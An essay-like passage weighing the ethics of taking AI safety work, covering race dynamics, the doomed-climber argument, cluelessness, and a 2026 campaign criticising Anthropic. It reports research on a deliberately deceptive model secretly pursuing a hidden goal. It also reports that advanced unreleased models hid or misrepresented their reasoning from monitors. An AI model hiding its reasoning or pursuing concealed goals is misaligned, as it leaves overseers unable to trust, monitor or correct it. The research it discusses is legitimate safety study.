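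Some critics make a similar complaint about Anthropic, whose founders left OpenAI to build a company that would put safety first. They say that by adding another strong competitor, the founders sped up the race more than their safety research could make up for. Anthropic has answered that the most important research requires advanced models. In 2023, for instance, its researcher Evan Hubinger was building a version of Claude that secretly aimed to say "paperclip" as often as possible, to test whether standard training would remove the deception. Anthropic's defence is strongest if the dangerous behaviour appears only in the newest models. If it also appears in older ones, researchers can study it without helping to build anything more powerful.

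### Lending a company a good name

Safety researchers can also do harm by making a company look trustworthy. Liron Shapira, a commentator on AI safety, accepts that Anthropic's staff are sincerely worried. But in a debate with Rob Miles, who makes videos about AI, he said that "if they're building AI, that makes it okay for anybody to build AI" (Albergotti, 2025, *White House feud with Anthropic reveals broader AI safety concerns*). Miles thought Anthropic was well placed to handle the safety problem, though he would prefer that nobody was moving towards superintelligence.

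Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, makes a different objection, that Anthropic marketed itself with a "veneer of safety" while focusing too much on distant catastrophes and too little on present harms such as ordinary chatbot errors. Someone who doubts the catastrophe has more reason than most to take this objection seriously.

A newcomer adds almost nothing to a company's reputation, so this kind of harm matters much more when a famous scientist joins. A good reputation can also be useful, since officials may listen to a company that asks for stricter rules, though whether that helps depends on the rules.

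### Chalk for a doomed climber

In *AI Safety*, the philosophers Cappelen, Dever and Hawthorne (2024) argue that safety work can be dangerous even if it works as intended. They imagine a rock climber who is certain to fall. When she is four feet up, she asks you for chalk, which will help her climb higher but won't stop her from falling. You should refuse, because a fall now will break a few bones and a fall from higher up may kill her.

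Their argument about AI has four premises:

- A safety failure will happen. They define this as an event directly responsible for at least 10,000 deaths.
- The more powerful you expect AI to be when it first fails, the worse you expect the world to be.
- Safety measures raise the power you expect AI to have when it first fails.
- If you expect an action to make things worse, you shouldn't take it.

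Together these premises imply that nobody should make AI safer. The argument doesn't apply to sterilising surgical instruments, because clean instruments don't become more dangerous over time. Cappelen and his co-authors present the argument as a puzzle, since the reasoning looks sound but the conclusion looks wrong. They challenge readers to say which premise is false.

A simple model shows how safety measures can increase expected damage. Suppose that a failure in the first year does one unit of damage, and that the damage a failure would do doubles every year. If AI has a 60 per cent chance of failing each year, the expected damage from the first failure is 3 units. If safety measures cut the yearly chance to 55 per cent, the expected damage rises to 5.5 units, because the failure tends to come later, when it does more damage.

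If we drop the first premise and assume that any AI that gets through ten years without failing is safe for good, the expected damage is 2.7 units when the yearly chance of failure is 60 per cent, 9.4 when it is 1 per cent, and 1 when it is 0.1 per cent. Under this assumption, fairly good safety leads to more expected damage than poor safety, but excellent safety leads to less than either.

Optimists hope to reach that level. Cappelen and colleagues doubt that anyone can, for three reasons. Every safety measure depends on fallible people, rules and off switches, which limits its reliability. Preventing all disasters requires ever greater precision, whereas a powerful system can do damage without aiming at all. And even if AI helps with safety as much as it adds to the danger, the danger will sometimes get ahead. They compare this to Superman and his enemy Lex Luthor both growing stronger.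 Luthor needs only a brief advantage to cause a disaster, and the later that happens, the worse the disaster will be.

Another reply is to soften the fall instead of preventing it, by limiting the damage a failure does. They accept this in ordinary cases, such as developing an antiviral drug against a virus that an AI is about to release. But they think it is harder to undo a catastrophe than to prevent one, and that measures to limit damage may also delay the first failure. They concede that handles fixed to the cliff could be a great idea, since a climber can grab them while falling as well as while climbing.

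The third reply is that a worse first disaster doesn't always mean a worse world. In one example, a terrorist plans to blow up a village of 2,000 people, then a town of 30,000, then a city of 400,000, and you can save only the village. Saving it is obviously right, even though the first attack then kills 30,000 people instead of 2,000, because the total falls from 432,000 to 430,000. Cappelen and colleagues answer that nobody can be sure the later disasters will happen regardless, since a small early one might lead people to prevent them. Safety measures might also make the worst disaster happen sooner, because AI that seems safe attracts more funding. Both points are fair, but they mean that the second premise needs a separate argument in each case.

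The woman can't reject the first premise just because she puts the chance of extinction at 3 per cent. She might think that an AI failure that kills 10,000 people is far more likely. But she has a good reason to doubt the second premise for the largest failures. She counts only people now alive, so no failure can kill more than 8 billion, and once AI is powerful enough to do that, delaying the failure gives everyone more years to live. She can also choose work to which the third premise doesn't apply. For example, she could run tests that persuade a company to stop training a model, rather than make it safer for the company to continue.

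### Saving a future full of suffering

So far, harm has meant making extinction more likely, but some people worry that preventing extinction could itself be harmful. Pettigrew reached that conclusion for a risk-averse donor who fears a long and miserable future. Someone who maximises expected value can reach it too if she thinks bad futures are likely enough. *Rethinking the Value of Working on AI Safety* points out that people slaughter about 100 billion animals a year, and that if humanity survives, it might spread factory farming to other planets or run simulations full of suffering minds. The paper argues that even if there is only a 10 per cent chance that people won't give up factory farming, the expected value of preventing extinction is unclear and might be extremely negative.

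Farming already involves about 12 animals a year for every living person. If one farmed animal's life is bad enough to outweigh a month of a good human life, the harm farming does each year is about equal to the good that everyone alive enjoys in that year.

An animal welfare worker considering a move to AI safety described three possible futures, in which AI ignores human values, serves the values people have now, or serves better ones. The worker feared that safety work mostly makes the second more likely, which would lead to a big future but not a good one. This worry assumes that the first future is no worse than the second, but it could easily be worse, because an AI that replaced humanity might itself create minds that suffer. The objection also applies to malaria prevention, since most of the children it saves will eat meat. Anyone convinced by it therefore has more reason to fund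 campaigns for hens than to choose malaria nets over safety work.

### When nobody can tell which way it goes

You can put 25 per cent on the chance of harm only if you can estimate it. *Cluelessness* is the claim that for many acts we can't estimate the net effect at all. In 2016 Hilary Greaves distinguished two kinds, simple and complex. If you stop to help a stranger carry a pushchair, you may change whom she meets that day and eventually who is born, but you have no more reason to expect a bad result from helping than from walking past. This is simple cluelessness, and you can reasonably ignore it. Complex cluelessness arises when there are serious reasons on both sides and no good way to weigh them. AI safety courses, for example, train people who can spot dangerous systems and people who can build them.

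Suppose the woman thinks any figure from 10 to 60 per cent is a reasonable estimate of her chance of doing harm, and that harm and help would be equally large. On the hopeful estimate, her work saves about 1,900 people in expectation if the chance of harm is 10 per cent, and kills about 480 if it is 60 per cent. Under one possible rule, she has to prefer safety work to donating only if it comes out ahead on every reasonable estimate. Here it doesn't, so she may choose either. Mogensen has argued that if people care about the far future, such a rule doesn't even require them to prefer a leading malaria charity to one that grants wishes to sick children.

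*Rethinking the Value of Working on AI Safety* recommends responding to cluelessness by spreading effort among several causes. A commenter noticed that the essay moves between two positions. Diversifying makes sense if safety work is slightly more likely to help than to harm, but if nobody has any idea whether it helps, there is no reason to support either it or its opposite. The writer admitted to having no idea, and leaned towards causes with shorter chains of effects, such as caring for family or local animals.

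But the writer saw that this might not help either. Comforting a child who has fallen off a skateboard could, through an unlikely chain of events, encourage a future dictator. Malaria prevention has more plausible long-run effects on population size, economic growth and the number of animals people eat, and nobody knows whether these are good or bad overall. Someone who rejects AI safety because its distant effects are unknown should therefore be just as unsure about malaria nets.

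Nets still have an advantage for the woman because she counts only people now alive. Trials and surveys show that nets save lives, while safety work could lead to deaths within the next few decades. But she needs a reason to leave out future people. She might say that she has special duties to people who exist, or that she can't reasonably act on effects that nobody can predict. If her only reason is that this makes the sums easier, she still faces Greaves's problem.

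### "Not a safe AI company"

On 18 November 2026, the day before Anthropic's shares began trading, the non-profit Center for AI Safety raised several of these worries about the company in a public campaign, *The MisAnthropic Statement*. The statement accuses Anthropic of racing to build AI that can improve itself while itself warning that such AI could escape human control. It also accuses the company of using "safety branding" to court investors, employees and the public, and concludes that "Anthropic is not a safe AI company".

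More than 1,000 people had signed it within a week, according to Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026), in *AISN #86*, the Center's newsletter. They include the computer scientist Judea Pearl, the psychologist Steven Pinker and Nate Soares, who leads the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. Guillaume Verdon, who founded a movement to build AI as fast as possible, signed too. Constantin (2026), in *‘Not a safe AI company’*, notes that these people rarely agree about AI. Their agreement is therefore evidence about how Anthropic behaves, but not about how likely a catastrophe is. A few signatories have founded rival companies.

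Anyone can check some of the charges. In February, Anthropic removed a promise to pause development unilaterally if its safeguards were inadequate. Mint's *Anthropic is not a safe AI company?* reports that the company's filing for investors described a "virtuous cycle" in which each version of Claude helps to build the next. The Center also says Anthropic tried to weaken AI bills in California and New York, but how far that is true depends on how one reads the company's proposals.

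Anthropic didn't immediately respond when asked about the statement, according to The National's *Anthropic IPO not worth 'risking lives of loved ones', petitioners say* (2026). It had answered similar charges before. Its chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, defended the February change by saying it "wouldn't actually help anyone" to stop training while competitors went on (quoted in Fortune, June 2026). In September the company said it had "some of the strongest safeguards in the industry" and had always been open about the risks, as City AM's *Anthropic touts ‘strongest safeguards’ as AI warning dogs IPO push* reports.

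Kaplan may be right that a lone pause would achieve little, but every AI company can make the same argument, and if they all act on it, none will ever pause. His argument also assumes that competitors wouldn't follow. OpenAI told reporters in September that it had recently paused training of its most advanced models, according to the Los Angeles Times article *Anthropic and OpenAI sound alarm on AI safety* (2026), so pauses are at least possible.

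Anthropic's September defence was a reply to Jacob Coxon, who resigned after three years as a researcher at OpenAI and Anthropic. He said that Anthropic's staff understood the danger but were "locked in a race to get there first", believing that no rival would be as responsible (Fortune, September 2026). Two current employees publicly agreed with him, according to the Associated Press article *Anthropic researcher resigns with warning about the dangers of AI development*.

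Later reporting suggests that his worry is widespread. Drawing on more than two dozen sources, Mills (2026) reports in *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* that many employees of the two companies no longer believe their strongest unreleased models can be safely released, because the models have been difficult or impossible to control in internal tests. The most advanced ones have hidden their reasoning from the people monitoring them or misrepresented it. Some insiders think the problem is fixable. Others want to stop training new models, and several fear that executives will put profits first.

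OpenAI replied that it had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic said that keeping a model inside the company "doesn't make it safe". It added that it may slow down or hold back even to its own disadvantage, and pointed out that it had delayed training a recent model to improve security.

This news offers reasons both for and against taking a safety job. The companies plainly have unsolved problems, and if they stop releasing their strongest models, only insiders will be able to study those models. But if hundreds of worried employees haven't been able to slow their employers down much, one more may not be able to either.

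### Inside or outside

The Anthropic employee who saw a 25 per cent chance of disaster was arguing with people who thought AI workers deserve the same stigma as tobacco workers. One of them said that tobacco kills about 8 million people a year, while superintelligence could kill 8 billion. At a credence of 3 per cent, that is 240 million expected deaths, or thirty years of tobacco deaths. The employee answered that most people at AI companies don't believe they are doing harm, so taking the job shows no unusual failure of character. Others replied that ignorance doesn't excuse people who have heard the arguments. Someone who has estimated the danger can hardly claim ignorance, and has to argue that the expected benefit of the work is larger than the expected harm.

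That claim depends partly on how hard the problem is. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, thinks Anthropic looks very good if its methods, applied with enough care and competence, can solve the problem. If the problem is much harder than that, he thinks things look grim for everyone, however responsible one company is. A person with 3 per cent credence probably believes the problem is on the easier side, so she has more reason than a pessimist to join a careful company, but less reason to think the company needs her.

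If she turned the job down, the company would hire someone else. If that person were almost as good, her taking the job would add only a little help and a little harm, in much the same ratio as before. She adds most if she would speak up when her replacement would keep quiet.

Government work avoids some of the dangers, because an official doesn't make any company's models better. In *AI #195*, Mowshowitz suggests becoming a congressional staffer. But President Trump has called talk of AI's risks to humanity a "hoax", so a federal employee might achieve little for some years, though states are passing laws of their own. A badly written law can also backfire, for instance by overriding stricter state rules.

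Researchers at non-profits and at universities, where Aaronson now does his safety research, are freer to criticise companies and to publish what companies would prefer to keep quiet. However, outsiders usually can't examine unreleased models, and their work can still do harm, because a company can use a published safety method to build something more powerful.

Suppose access to the newest models would make the woman twice as effective at a company as at a non-profit, and any harm would be as large as the good. If her chance of doing harm is 25 per cent at the company and 5 per cent at the non-profit, the company job is worth 2 × (0.75 − 0.25) = 1 and the non-profit job 0.95 − 0.05 = 0.9. If her chance of doing harm at the company is 30 per cent instead, that job is worth only 0.8. She can't estimate such chances to within five percentage points, so unless one job clearly suits her better,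 she might reasonably prefer the one less likely to do harm.

She could also stay in her profession and donate, which *Rethinking the Value of Working on AI Safety* favours for people who are unsure of their cause or think catastrophe unlikely. A donor can change causes quickly, but a specialist who has spent years building skills and a reputation may explain away signs that her work is doing harm. The essay also warns that money can weaken a donor's commitment. That risk is at least as great for someone whose savings are in an AI company's shares.

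If she joins a company, she can reduce that danger by writing down beforehand what would make her leave, such as a broken safety promise or an order to hide a test result, and by giving the list to a friend who doesn't work there. She can also decide in advance what to do with her shares. Coxon has pledged to donate his.
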